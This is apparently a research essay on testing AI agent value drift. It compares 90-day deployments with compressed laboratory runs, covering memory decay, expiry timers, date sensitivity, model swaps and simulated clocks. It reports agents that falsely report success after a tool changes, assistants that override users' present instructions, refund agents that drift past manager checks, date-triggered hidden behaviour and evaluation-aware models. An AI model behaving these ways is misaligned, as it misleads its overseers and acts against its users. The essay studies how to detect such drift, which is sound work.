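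The effect of a count-triggered update can still depend on clock time if the agent keeps working while it trains. Suppose an update takes 10 minutes. In the deployment, which has one interaction every 36 minutes, the old model handles at most one interaction during the update and usually none. In the laboratory, which has one every 6 seconds, it handles 100, which is the whole next batch. The laboratory's model therefore always learns from an outdated version's behavior, while the deployed model almost never does.

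To reproduce drift from weight updates, a compressed run has to preserve the number of gradient steps, the learning rate, any running averages, and the content and order of the batches. It also has to start each update after the same interaction as in the deployment and use the updated model to produce the interactions that follow. Merging several updates into one large batch would be faster but would remove the intermediate models whose behavior shapes the later data.

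One run is not enough to establish when drift will start. Xu and colleagues gave three runs of a reward-based training method the same problems in the same order. All three collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates respectively. This was a breakdown in skill rather than values, but it shows how much chance can affect the timing.

Waiting for each update to finish limits how fast the test can run. If each update takes 10 minutes, 36 updates add six hours to the six-hour run and halve its compression factor from 360 to 180. Adding machines helps only if it shortens each update.

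## Parts of an agent that read the clock

A gradient step has no time variable, but the software around a model often does. A memory store may weaken its entries by the hour, a timer may delete or rewrite them overnight, and a date in the prompt may change what the model writes. All three depend on the clock, so they violate the update condition.

### Memories that fade

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives three practical reasons to make an agent forget: irrelevant memories dilute search results, they take up storage, and old memories crowd out recent ones. Many designs use an exponential forgetting curve inspired by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 experiments.

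Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, measure a memory's age in days. If the system stores memory $i$ at time $\tau_i$ with strength $v_i(0)$, its strength at time $t$ is

$$v_i(t) = v_i(0)\exp\left(-\lambda_i\,(t-\tau_i)^{\beta_i}\right)$$

The decay rate $\lambda_i$ is lower for important memories. The exponent $\beta_i$ is 0.8 in the store's long-term layer and 1.2 in its short-term layer, which gives the least important memories half-lives of 11.25 and 5.02 days, respectively. Each use of a memory strengthens it again.

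A Microsoft design from May counts hours. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, let the importance of a stored event decay as

$$I(t) = I_0\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.001 per hour, a half-life of about 29 days. They found that this rate worked best on 120,000 events from the public issue tracker of a code editor, and they suggest that the right half-life depends on the rhythm of the work.

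Stabile and Zimuel (2026), in *DMF*, a system from June, count newer interactions instead. A program gives each message a score $\Omega$ between 0 and 1, based on features such as its share of content words and whether it states a constraint. After $\Delta n$ newer interactions, the score is

$$\Omega_{\text{eff}} = \Omega\,\exp\left(-\lambda\,(1-\eta\,\Omega)\,\Delta n\right)$$

By default, $\lambda$ is 0.035 and $\eta$ is 0.5, which makes high-scoring messages fade more slowly. Half-lives range from about 22 to 35 interactions.

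Stabile and Zimuel object to clock time because a user who pauses for an hour may return to find that the agent's memories have weakened, although no new information has arrived. If decay depends on a count instead, the same sequence of messages leaves the same memory no matter when someone replays it. Stabile and Zimuel have in effect adopted the update condition as a design principle.

Their objection is stronger when the half-life is short. An hour's pause reduces a memory's weight by 0.1% at the Microsoft rate. In SuperLocalMemory, a released tool whose half-lives ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 hours in a simulated month, the same pause lowers the weight of a rarely used memory by 44%. The case for clock time is stronger over long absences. After two months without a message, a system that decays memories by count still treats the last notes as fresh, even though the prices and policies they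 describe may have changed.

The table shows how much weight a memory from the first interaction would keep if the agent never used it again.

| System | Half-life | Left after the 90-day deployment | Left after the six-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft design | 29 days | 12% | 99% |
| FadeMem, long-term layer | 11.25 days | 3% | 97% |
| FadeMem, short-term layer | 5.02 days | 0% | 98% |
| SuperLocalMemory, often used | 7.8 hours | 0% | 59% |
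| SuperLocalMemory, rarely used | 1.2 hours | 0% | 3% |
| DMF, score of 0.5 | 26 interactions | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, ninety days are 2,160 hours, and $e^{-2.16}$ is about 0.12, while $e^{-0.006}$ is about 0.99. The Microsoft design applies this decay to events still waiting for consolidation, so the row shows what would happen if a store applied the same rate to every note.

SuperLocalMemory still forgets during the fast run, but only after far too many interactions. It deletes a memory once its weight falls to 5%, which takes about five hours if the memory is rarely used. In that time, the deployed assistant handles 8 more interactions and the laboratory assistant handles about 3,000. As with the leaky accumulator, the outcome depends on the ratio of the interval between interactions to the half-life.

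### How fading could change which values an agent retrieves

Suppose a customer-service agent ranks its notes by relevance multiplied by weight, and each note's weight decays at a rate of 0.001 per hour. On the first day, the agent stores a manager's instruction to check before granting a refund. This note has a relevance of 0.9 to refund requests. Every day after that, the agent stores a note that a customer was pleased with a quick refund, with a relevance of 0.6. After about 17 days, the instruction has lost a third of its weight and the newest customer note outranks it. In the six-hour run, the instruction still scores 0.89 at the end and ranks first throughout.

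If the agent reads only the top note, the deployed version will start granting refunds without checking, but the laboratory version won't. The effect would be weaker if the agent read several notes at once. If the first-day note instead recorded a bad habit, the deployed version would gradually lose that habit, and the laboratory results would overestimate the drift.

At first, this would only be a loss of recall, but it could become value drift if the agent's quick refunds earned praise and led to more notes favoring them.

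Some of these systems also use the clock in other places. When a new memory in FadeMem contradicts an old one, the system weakens the old one according to the difference in their ages, up to a maximum at the end of a fixed window. Suppose the window is 30 days and the company replaces a rule on day 60. The old rule gets the maximum penalty in the deployment, but in the laboratory the two rules are four hours apart, so the exponent in the penalty is less than 1% of its maximum. The two rules therefore keep nearly equal strength, and the laboratory agent may keep following the old one.

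The Microsoft design also makes some memories slow to appear. When it consolidates an event, the full record stays available, but the summary starts out "silent" and gains activation along the curve

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-168)/48}}$$

where $t$ is in hours. The agent can retrieve the summary once $A$ reaches 0.5, which takes a week. After six hours, $A$ is only 0.03, so a fast run would end before the agent could retrieve a single summary. If summaries drop qualifications or make lessons too broad, the laboratory would miss the resulting drift. Kerestecioglu and colleagues did not test this part of their design. They set every memory to full activation in all their experiments, because their benchmark contains no repeated retrieval over weeks.

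Counting interactions makes forgetting reproducible, but it doesn't protect an agent's values. Stabile and Zimuel give the user constraint "Do not use external APIs" a score of 0.68. At the default settings, the score falls below the removal threshold of 0.05 after 113 newer interactions, and the constraint leaves active memory. This takes less than three days in the deployment and about 11 minutes in the laboratory run. The system archives the original text and can retrieve it if a later question matches it.

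Clock time can still affect an agent that uses DMF in two ways. First, DMF includes timestamps in the text that the model reads, so the model's response to its memories may depend on the clock even though their selection depends on step count. Second, if a developer stored the output of half-hourly checks as interactions, those entries would push out older ones on a schedule. A deployment with 40 user messages a day would then add 88 entries a day, 48 of them from the checks.

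None of these four papers measures whether forgetting changes what an agent favors. Wei and colleagues came closest. They simulated 30 days of use and found that FadeMem kept 82.1% of "critical facts", a category that includes users' preferences and constraints, while Mem0, a widely used memory system, kept 78.4%. These figures measure recall, but an agent can remember a preference and still act against it, and the 17.9% of critical facts that FadeMem lost may or may not have affected the agent's behavior. The other papers measured how well a system kept useful records or answered factual questions.

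### Expiry dates

Timers act on a schedule instead of gradually. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has one in its memory feature. When GitHub (2026) opened the feature to users in January, facts about a software project expired after 28 days "to prevent stale information". In March, GitHub extended the feature to every individual subscriber who had not opted out (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). According to GitHub's documentation, the software deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart when Copilot validates and uses an entry.

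Deleting memories that go unused for a month favors whatever comes up often. Suppose a team's memory contains a preference for short variable names and a warning never to change the payroll tables without asking the finance department. The agent uses the preference every day but needs the warning only at the end of each quarter, and by then the warning has expired. Warnings about rare but serious mistakes are especially likely to be lost this way.

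The six-hour run would keep both entries. A laboratory that shortened the timer by the compression factor of 360 would delete unused entries after 1 hour and 52 minutes. The payroll example is inferred from the rule, and GitHub does not report observing such a loss. Copilot also checks a stored fact against the current code before using it. A careful team would put the warning in the project's permanent instructions.

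Expiry can also help. According to VS Code's documentation, a user who asks the agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it, and permanent deletion takes a separate step in the settings. If a harmful preference is stored and nobody deletes it, the timer will eventually remove it unless the agent keeps using it. A fast run would end before the harmful entry could expire.

### Nightly jobs and scheduled wake-ups

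OpenClaw's nightly consolidation is a better-documented example of a timer that rewrites memory. *Dreaming* describes the job as opt-in, so only assistants whose users have enabled it go through 90 consolidations in 90 days. An earlier version could be set to run every night, every 12 hours or every 6 hours, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

That choice could matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a qualification with a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite has a 16% chance of lasting through 90 nightly rewrites. Over the same 90 days, with the same number of user messages, that chance falls to 3% with a rewrite every 12 hours and to less than 0.1% with one every 6 hours. The six-hour laboratory run contains at most two such rewrites, so the chance there is at least 96%.

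OpenClaw's actual losses are probably smaller. In the job's last phase, a language model compares new material with the current MEMORY.md and decides what to add, merge or replace. OpenClaw's documentation describes a limit on how much earlier text one rewrite may lose. If the rewrite fails validation, the software only appends new entries. These safeguards protect existing notes whether or not they are worth keeping.

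One timer can also depend on another. OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory* warns that dreaming never runs if the agent's heartbeat, its regular wake-up signal, is not firing. A laboratory that switched off the heartbeat to save time would also switch off consolidation. The agent might still process every test message correctly, so the omission would be easy to miss.

Scheduled wake-ups make the number of steps an agent takes depend on elapsed time, because the half-hourly checks continue even if the user is on vacation. Each check might still have the same effect at any speed. If the checks shared one session, its context would keep growing while nobody wrote to the agent, and the agent could start imitating its own earlier checks.

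OpenClaw's consolidation job reads transcripts only from interactive sessions, so heartbeats and scheduled jobs can't enter lasting memory through this job directly. They can still affect the agent indirectly. For example, if the agent sends an email during a morning check, the reply may arrive as an ordinary message in the afternoon and enter its memory that way.

Compression can also give a timed process too much influence. In the Microsoft design, a memory stays open to revision for 60 minutes after the agent retrieves it. The deployed assistant handles one or two interactions in that time, while the laboratory assistant handles 600. A single retrieval in the laboratory could expose a stored preference to hundreds of revisions, which might produce drift that the deployment would never show.

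### Today's date in the prompt

Many models come with a chat template, code that formats a request before the model reads it. Some templates insert the current date, often without the user seeing it. Developers have a good reason to supply dates, because Kerestecioglu and colleagues found that including the current date and timestamping retrieved memories raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

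In November, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested how the date affects models' answers when it should make no difference. They gave six open models questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, instruction following and programming. The software always chose the most probable token, and runs with the same date produced identical answers, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the date.

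Changing the date within the 2024 to 2026 range switched a median of 6.6% of items between correct and incorrect. Averages ranged from 2.7% for Mistral's model to 15.9% for SmolLM3. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%, about the same as the 4.2% switched by changing a minor technical setting, the number of requests the computer processed together.

The average score moved by only about 2 percentage points, because most of the switches canceled out. A change of that size is close to what chance would produce. Each benchmark had 96 questions, so 6.6% is about six answers, and if each were equally likely to switch in either direction, the score would typically move by about 2 points.

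Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) had reported larger gaps in September, in *Dating the Model*, after testing nine models on six datasets using every date in a year. Scores on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on mathematics. These figures are consistent with the 2 points in the November study, because scores on the best and worst dates of a year differ much more than scores on two dates picked at random.

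No date was consistently better across 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. A date that helped one model was no more likely to help another than chance would predict. But individual correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, so a model's score on a given test can still rise or fall over the year. GPT-5.1's score varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025. In a comparison on one model, changing the date caused about as much variation as rewording the system prompt.

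These studies mostly measured accuracy. In the experiment closest to a test of values, Zahran and colleagues gave the models 100 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often any model refused them. This is mildly reassuring, but refusing harmless requests is a narrow measure of caution, and the models did not have to choose between competing goals.

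The date can still distort the results of a test for value drift. Suppose a laboratory gives a deployed agent 200 choices between two values on day 1 and repeats them on day 90. If those choices are as sensitive to the date as the benchmark questions, about 13 of them could change without any drift. The six-hour run would avoid this noise unless it passed midnight and the date changed. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing and recording the date in every evaluation. None of the 11 evaluation tools they examined does this by default.

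Keeping the date fixed during testing would separate a change in the agent from a response to the calendar, but it would also hide any behavior that appears only on later dates. A laboratory therefore needs to test the day-90 agent twice, once with the original date and once with the current one. Monitors also need to be tested on more than one date. When Zahran and colleagues calibrated probes of a model's internal activity on one date, the probes missed 2.4% of harmful prompts. On the dates that changed the model's output most, they missed 3.7% to 4.4%.

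Changing the date in a prompt doesn't change everything that a model associates with the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) told models that it was a certain year. When asked for the year, the models gave the one they had been told in 94.6% of cases, but when they continued phrases such as "In 2030 there", the tense of the next verb matched that year in only 1.7%. A simulated date may therefore change the date an agent reports without changing its other time-dependent behavior.

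### When a response to the date could last

A response to the date is not value drift by itself, because restoring the old date restores the old answer. It could have a lasting effect if the agent saved the altered answer to memory. For example, a change of date might change a borderline refund decision on day 20, the customer might praise the agent, and the agent's note about it might influence later decisions. If the date acts as noise, it would make individual histories diverge without pushing them all in one direction.

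The date can also affect weight updates. Zahran and colleagues prepared training examples that differed only in their dates and compared the first gradients. For one small Llama model, the gradients under random dates had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 to the gradient under the original date, where 1 would mean the same direction. They found no difference in the trained models' behavior, but they used only 64 examples. An agent that trains on its own dated conversations would make many such updates, and one small run can't show their cumulative effect.

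Researchers can deliberately train a model to behave differently depending on the date. Zahran and colleagues note that researchers did this in 2024, using dates as triggers for hidden behavior.

### Gaps between messages

An agent that sees timestamps can also react to the time since the last message. TicToc, the test of tool use that Cheng and colleagues released in October 2025, used different gaps before the last question depending on the subject. The gap was around three seconds, three minutes or three hours in a conversation about share prices, and around three minutes, three days or three months in one about airline baggage rules. A sensible agent would look up the share price again after three hours but could rely on the baggage rules after three minutes.

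When given timestamps, most of the 18 models called tools more often, even when people thought a new call was unnecessary. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", helped little. Qwen3 models included a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

The models did call tools more often after many turns than after few, even when Cheng and colleagues compared only conversations with similar time gaps, of around three minutes or around three days. The models may have been using the number of turns as a rough sign that information was old. If so, their judgment depended on the step count rather than the clock, and a fast run can reproduce it.

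That convenience may not last, because models can be trained to take account of elapsed time. When Cheng and colleagues trained five small models on human preferences from some of the scenarios, the models agreed with people much more often on the others. Siavoshian and colleagues found that a small model trained with timestamps in its prompt chose the right time-dependent action in 99% of cases, slightly better than with their hidden time signal. As developers train agents to notice elapsed time, a laboratory that sends a message every 6 seconds will imitate a deployment less well.

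This could affect values through the way an agent treats permission. Suppose a user tells an agent to go ahead without asking. An agent that notices time might treat the permission as out of date after three months and ask again. In the six-hour run, the permission is never more than a few hours old, so the same agent might keep relying on it and write many notes about working without confirmation. The laboratory run would then show more drift than the deployment would produce.

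TicToc measured decisions about tools, and the prompt-date studies mostly measured whether answers were correct. They show that models can be sensitive to time, but not that this sensitivity changes an agent's priorities. None of them gave two copies of an agent the same messages with different dates or time gaps, let both save memories, and then compared their priorities when both saw the same date. The size and direction of any value drift from dates or gaps therefore remain unknown.

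## Changes in the world around the agent

An agent whose update rule doesn't depend on clock time can still drift differently over 90 days than over six hours, because it receives different inputs. Facts and preferences go out of date, providers replace models and tools, and people make new kinds of requests.

A simple model separates the agent's part from the world's. Sort the requests into kinds, let $p_k(d)$ be the share of kind $k$ on day $d$, and let $h_k$ be the average shift in the agent's priorities that one such request leaves behind. After $N$ interactions, the expected drift is

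$$D_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_k p_k(d_n)\, h_k$$

The shifts $h_k$ are step-counted, so a laboratory can measure them at any speed, but the shares $p_k(d)$ depend on events in the world. Suppose a company recalls a faulty heater on day 46, and injury claims, which its assistant has never handled, make up 20% of requests from then on. By day 90, the assistant with 40 interactions a day has handled 360 of these claims. A six-hour run scripted from the first week's requests contains none. Real shifts don't simply add up as they do in this formula, but a more realistic formula would also have to include the 360 claims missing from the run.

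### A changing agent and a changing standard

If an assistant breaks more rules in June than in March, either the assistant or the rules may have changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses two machine learning terms for changes in the world: data drift, in which the inputs change, and concept drift, in which the desired output for a given input changes. Data drift can change an agent that learns from its inputs. Concept drift can make an agent's behavior wrong even if the agent has not changed.

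The heater recall could change the assistant's priorities. Most of the injury claims are genuine, so the assistant approves them without asking for evidence. Customers thank it, and it writes notes about how well this works. If it goes on to waive evidence for unrelated products after the recall ends, its priorities have drifted, even though the company's rule about evidence never changed.

*Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) gives a real example of the opposite case. Illingworth told an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material on AI in education then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and the tool filtered it out for months. It never produced an error message because it was doing exactly what the instruction required, even though its user's idea of a good source had changed.

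A laboratory can separate the two cases by restoring a copy of the agent from the first day. Let $s_d(A)$ be the share of agent $A$'s decisions that meet the standard in force on day $d$, on one fixed set of test cases. Then

$$s_{90}(A_{90}) - s_1(A_1) = \big[s_{90}(A_{90}) - s_{90}(A_1)\big] + \big[s_{90}(A_1) - s_1(A_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the change in the agent, and the second is that of the change in the standard. If the score has fallen from 95% to 70% and the restored copy also scores 70% by the new standard, the changes in the agent have had no net effect. If the restored copy still scores 95%, the changes in the agent account for the whole fall. The first bracket can also be positive, for example when the agent has read about the new policy and adapted to it.

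*Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) isolates the second bracket by keeping the text of a stored procedure fixed while changing what the task requires. Because an agent can have an outdated procedure in memory without following it, the researchers decided in advance which features of an answer would show that the agent had used the old procedure.

Sometimes the steps an agent takes change its behavior, and a later change in the world makes the new behavior harmful. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents completed one to ten tasks with a tool, and their successes made them stop checking how it worked. When the researchers then changed one detail of the tool's interface without telling them, the agents failed but reported success. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents without experience. The study measured tool use rather than values, but the habit formed through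 countable steps, so a fast run would reproduce it. The habit would look harmless unless the run also included the change to the tool.

### Facts that go out of date

In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) measured how much outdated memories harm agents' performance. Their agents attempted each task six times in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. After the third attempt, the researchers edited the apps' databases to change the correct answer or action, without telling the agents. In a control condition, the databases stayed the same. The table shows success rates over the last three attempts on 700 tasks, and the number of irreversible actions aimed at the wrong target, such as a payment to a stranger, in 849 attempts at action tasks.

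| Agent | Databases unchanged | Databases changed | Wrong-target actions after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |
| Retrieves its old notes | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 |
| Checks its notes against live data | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |

On questions with a factual answer, the accuracy of the agent that relied on old notes fell from 97.6% to 1.5%. In all 1,260 cases where it had found the correct answer before the change, it submitted the same answer afterward, which was a failure of accuracy rather than value drift.

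The experiment is harsher than most deployments because it changed the fact behind every task. At these success rates, memory would help overall as long as fewer than about 18% of the relevant facts had changed. If 1% of facts changed each week and the agent never updated its notes, it would reach that point after about 20 weeks. In six hours, fewer than one fact in 2,000 would change, so a fast test would show only the benefit of memory. The laboratory would also learn little about the safeguard in the last row, a check against live data, because almost none of the data would change during the test.

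Making notes expire worked less well than checking them. In a further test on 49 tasks with changes at irregular points, Ren and Zhang made notes expire after two, three or four attempts. Agents with expiring notes succeeded in 66% to 70% of attempts after a change, compared with 89% for an agent that checked its notes and used failed checks to repair them.

Agents can also fail even when someone has told them about the change. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, from August, used 234 scripted scenarios in which facts, rules and decisions changed over 18 to about 38 sessions. With one model, the best existing method gave the current answer 20.5% of the time. The paper's own method records which facts replace or depend on others, and it reached 36.3%. In a separate test, the model failed 36 of 306 questions even though the prompt contained every fact it needed. AI judges attributed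 16 of those failures to acting on an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Like AgingBench's revision failures, these are step-counted errors of accuracy.

*When Memory Spans Months*, a research page from the company Genies, reports a similar weakness over a simulated quarter, about as long as the 90-day deployment. The strongest systems scored only in the low 20s out of 100 at remembering information that earlier conversations had revised and contradicted.

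An outdated memory can contain a rule as well as a fact. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave agents a memory stating a constraint that a newer record had withdrawn. The agents could check only a few sources before deciding, and in about three-quarters of episodes their decision matched the old constraint. Keeping a withdrawn constraint is at least cautious, but acting on a revoked permission in the same way would be more dangerous.

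*Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) defines time-based expiry as information becoming invalid solely because its period of validity has passed, without any correction or replacement. For example, the note "I'm in Lisbon until Friday" is wrong by Saturday in the deployment, and the agent receives no message correcting it. If the user writes the same note at the start of a six-hour run on Monday, it stays true for the whole run.

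### Preferences that change without an announcement

People's preferences are usually fairly stable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in records of real user activity. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same subject, and in 13% the interest faded. Users rarely tell the assistant when their interest fades, so the assistant has to infer the change from what they no longer do.

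A life event can also change a preference. If someone who has always asked for late restaurant bookings mentions a new baby, a human assistant would start suggesting earlier tables. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this kind of inference. It links every preference change to a recorded life event and includes the old preference among the possible answers. A model that chooses the old preference has failed to update, so the benchmark can distinguish this failure from other errors.

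Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) describes a December study that tested nine models on 27,720 items. Accuracy was nearly perfect when users stated that a preference had changed, but 2.2% to 13.3% when an event implied the change. People scored 93.3%. The models did significantly worse than random guessing, so they must have systematically favored the old preference. Some worked out what the event meant for the user but were no more likely to act on it. These figures are secondhand and come from an article written by an AI, so they are weaker evidence than the other results here.

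If these findings hold up, they also complicate laboratory tests. Presenting the same exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points, but the models then began to override users' explicit preferences. A compressed run that looks like an evaluation could therefore exaggerate the models' inaccuracy and hide their tendency to override users.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, found further cases of assistants setting aside explicit instructions. Yang gave six models a history with a user who then changed direction. The models all kept positions based on that history, but differed in whether they let those positions affect the task. In an experiment with 360 people, some assistants supplied a letter of suspension, and 75% of the participants who received it sent it, including 11 who said they ultimately wanted a cancellation. These results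 are more relevant to values than the memory benchmarks are, because the assistant puts its old understanding of the user ahead of the user's present instruction.

### Models replaced under the same name

Many agents use a model that runs on a provider's computers and is reached at an address called an endpoint. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change the weights, safety policies and infrastructure behind an endpoint while the address stays the same. The agent may then refuse requests it used to accept. If the new model has different priorities, the agent has drifted even if it has taken no steps.

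Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints over more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x", requested one token, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared the averages from adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only very large differences. In tests on models they controlled, the underlying method could detect as little as one extra training step.

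The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in models with openly available weights, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details, and one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Two others did not reply.

The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive independently at that rate, a 90-day deployment has a 19% chance of at least one, while a six-hour run has a 0.06% chance. But the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one detected change was probably only a difference in how the software displayed tokens. A shift in first-token probabilities also doesn't show that the model's values changed.

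A changed system prompt can affect values more directly. Chauvin and colleagues mention three 2025 incidents in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed at the time to rogue employees and the third to a faulty update.

An agent's notes remain when its model changes, and the new model may respond to them differently. In tests by Liang and colleagues, notes about not asking for confirmation affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than Fable 5, although each model had written its own notes. Replacing one model with the other could suddenly change the effect of an old note. If the provider replaces the model without notice, this also undermines the comparison with a restored first-day agent, because restoring the notes doesn't bring back a model that the provider has withdrawn.

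The memory software can change too. *StaleBench* (2026) tested Mem0 and warned that a minor release can remove a memory mechanism from a program's default behavior without changing the documented interface. Fixing the version of everything in a laboratory test makes the results repeatable but leaves out the replacements that the deployed agent will go through.

### How much of the world a laboratory can supply

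Recorded changes are the easiest to supply. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares copies of Wikipedia from November 20, 2025, to February 1, 2026, and extracts facts that changed between them. It trains a model on 500 changed facts in each of three phases and also tests it on unchanged facts to detect damage to existing knowledge. A laboratory can present 73 days of real changes this way as fast as the model can train. One weakness is that a model whose original training data includes February may already know what changed in December.

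Scripted changes are less realistic, because whoever writes them decides what changes and how often. *ERRAND* (2026) runs an agent with frozen weights for 2,000 steps in a simulated world where paths close and prices move without notice. Its four schedules of different intensity show how sensitive the agent is to the rate of change, but not which rate a deployment will have. *EvoArena* (2026) puts computer tasks through a series of updates to their files, interfaces and rules while keeping the objective the same. Part of the standard for judging the agent therefore stays fixed, which makes it easier to tell whether the agent has adapted.

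A script can also give an agent a history of actions it would not have taken. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a personal assistant causes a problem by following a user's old preference, and the user then states a new rule. The researchers insert the same transcript into every agent's history and memory, which makes the comparison fair. But a more careful agent might have asked first and avoided the problem, and it still receives a memory of making the mistake.

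Changes that respond to the agent are harder still to reproduce in a test, and users who adapt to it are the clearest case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who received feedback reduced their reliance on unhelpful written hints from 29% to 4%. An unhelpful conversational assistant's success at persuading them fell from 61% to 42%, but that trend was not statistically significant. Adaptation can also make users less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people in which those whose assistant asked clarifying questions spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. A recording contains people's reactions to the agent they used at the time. If the tested agent asks more questions or makes more mistakes, the real users would have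 written different messages from then on, and a replay can't include those. Simulated users can respond, but only as their designers expect people to, and hired participants can't gain 90 days of experience in six hours.

Before an agent's release in December, nobody has a record of the scams, laws and product failures it will meet in March, or of the model its provider will substitute. A laboratory can script several possible futures and look for drift that appears in most of them, but it can't reproduce the distribution of drift in deployment because it doesn't know how likely each future is. It can reduce this problem by saving the agent's state and rerunning the test every month, replacing its guesses with events that have since happened.

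## How simulated clocks stand in for elapsed time

With a virtual clock, a laboratory can run an agent's software as if it were next March, but it cannot know what scams and product failures will occur that month. If the clock runs faster than real time, a test lasting hours can include all 90 nightly consolidations of a 90-day deployment.

### An agenda of events

Many virtual clocks use discrete-event simulation. The simulator keeps an agenda, a list of future events and the time each is due. It repeatedly takes the earliest event, sets the clock to that time and carries out the event, which may add more events to the agenda. Nothing happens between events, so the clock can jump directly from one event's time to the next.

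A simulator can also advance the clock in fixed steps and update the world at each one. With one-minute steps, 90 days would take 129,600 updates, nearly all of them uneventful. The assistant with 40 interactions a day has only 8,010 events in that time, including scheduled checks and consolidations.

*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an older kind of agent, which works from explicit beliefs, goals and plans rather than a language model. Developers often write a second version of such an agent for the simulator, and the two versions can diverge, so test results may be a poor guide to how the deployed agent behaves. Baiardi and colleagues want the same code to run in the simulator and in deployment.

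For a simulated clock to work, the agent's code must always get the time from the simulator, never from the machine's real clock. Otherwise one component may behave as if an hour had passed while the rest behave as if it were day 60.

How much of an agent's work the simulator treats as one event also matters. In a simulated exercise with several drones, Baiardi and colleagues found that some ways of dividing an agent's work into events could give misleading results. For example, if a simulator treats a whole customer-service interaction as one event, a customer's message of "never mind, I found the receipt" can't arrive until the agent has finished granting the refund, whereas a deployed agent might have seen it in time.

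### One simulated day

Suppose the assistant's Tuesday starts at midnight, with the half-hourly checks and the 3:00 consolidation already on the agenda. The clock jumps to 0:30, the assistant spends 6 seconds on a check, and the clock jumps to 1:00. At 3:00 a check and the consolidation are both due, so the simulator needs a fixed rule for which runs first. The consolidation takes a minute, and its edits carry Tuesday's date.

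At 9:10 a customer asks for a refund on a kettle. The assistant asks the warehouse whether the kettle has come back, and the simulator puts the warehouse's reply on the agenda for 9:22. The assistant also promises the customer an answer by 14:00 and sets itself a reminder, which goes on the agenda as another event. The warehouse's reply arrives 12 simulated minutes after the question, though only seconds of real time have passed. After the last message of the evening, only the checks are left on the agenda until midnight.

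If every interaction and check takes 6 seconds, a day with 40 interactions, 48 checks and one consolidation takes just under 10 minutes. Ninety such days take 14.7 hours, a compression factor of 147. The earlier six-hour run reached 360 partly because it left out nearly all the timers' work.

Jumping removes only idle time. If a deployment lasts $T$ and the agent and its tools are busy for a total of $B$, the highest possible compression factor is

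$$C_{\max} = \frac{T}{B}$$

Skipping idle time can make an agent that is busy 10% of the time run at most ten times faster, unless the laboratory also speeds up the model or the tools.

Jung and colleagues used their system, SCLATE, to simulate 40 calendar days, including 30 workdays of office-style tasks, in a median of 5.9 hours. This was 162 times faster than real time, but the 40 days contained only 346 rounds of work, each taking about a minute of real time. At that pace, the assistant's 3,600 interactions would take about 61 hours, and the speedup would fall to a factor of 35, even without the half-hourly checks.

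### Putting every component on the same clock

A simulated clock that jumps ahead while the agent's tools are running can make them fail. Suppose a coding agent starts software tests with a five-minute time limit, and the next event is 20 minutes away. If the clock jumps to that event before the tests finish, they fail for exceeding the limit. SCLATE avoids this with a hybrid clock, which runs at normal speed while the agent or a background job is busy and jumps only when everything is idle.

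Every program that uses the time also has to read it from the simulated clock. For example, suppose a test starts on today's date and has reached simulated day 60, and the agent's memory store gives its notes a half-life of 29 days. If the store dates new notes by the real clock but calculates their age by the simulated one, a note written a minute ago looks 60 days old and starts with a weight of 0.24. Notes from the first day have the same weight, so the agent no longer favors recent ones.

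The opposite mistake is harder to spot. If the store dates notes by the simulated clock but calculates their age by the real one, the newest note appears to be dated 60 days in the future, and its weight is 4.2. Every other weight is too high by the same factor, so the notes still rank in the right order. But their weights never fall, so the store never deletes anything for being too old.

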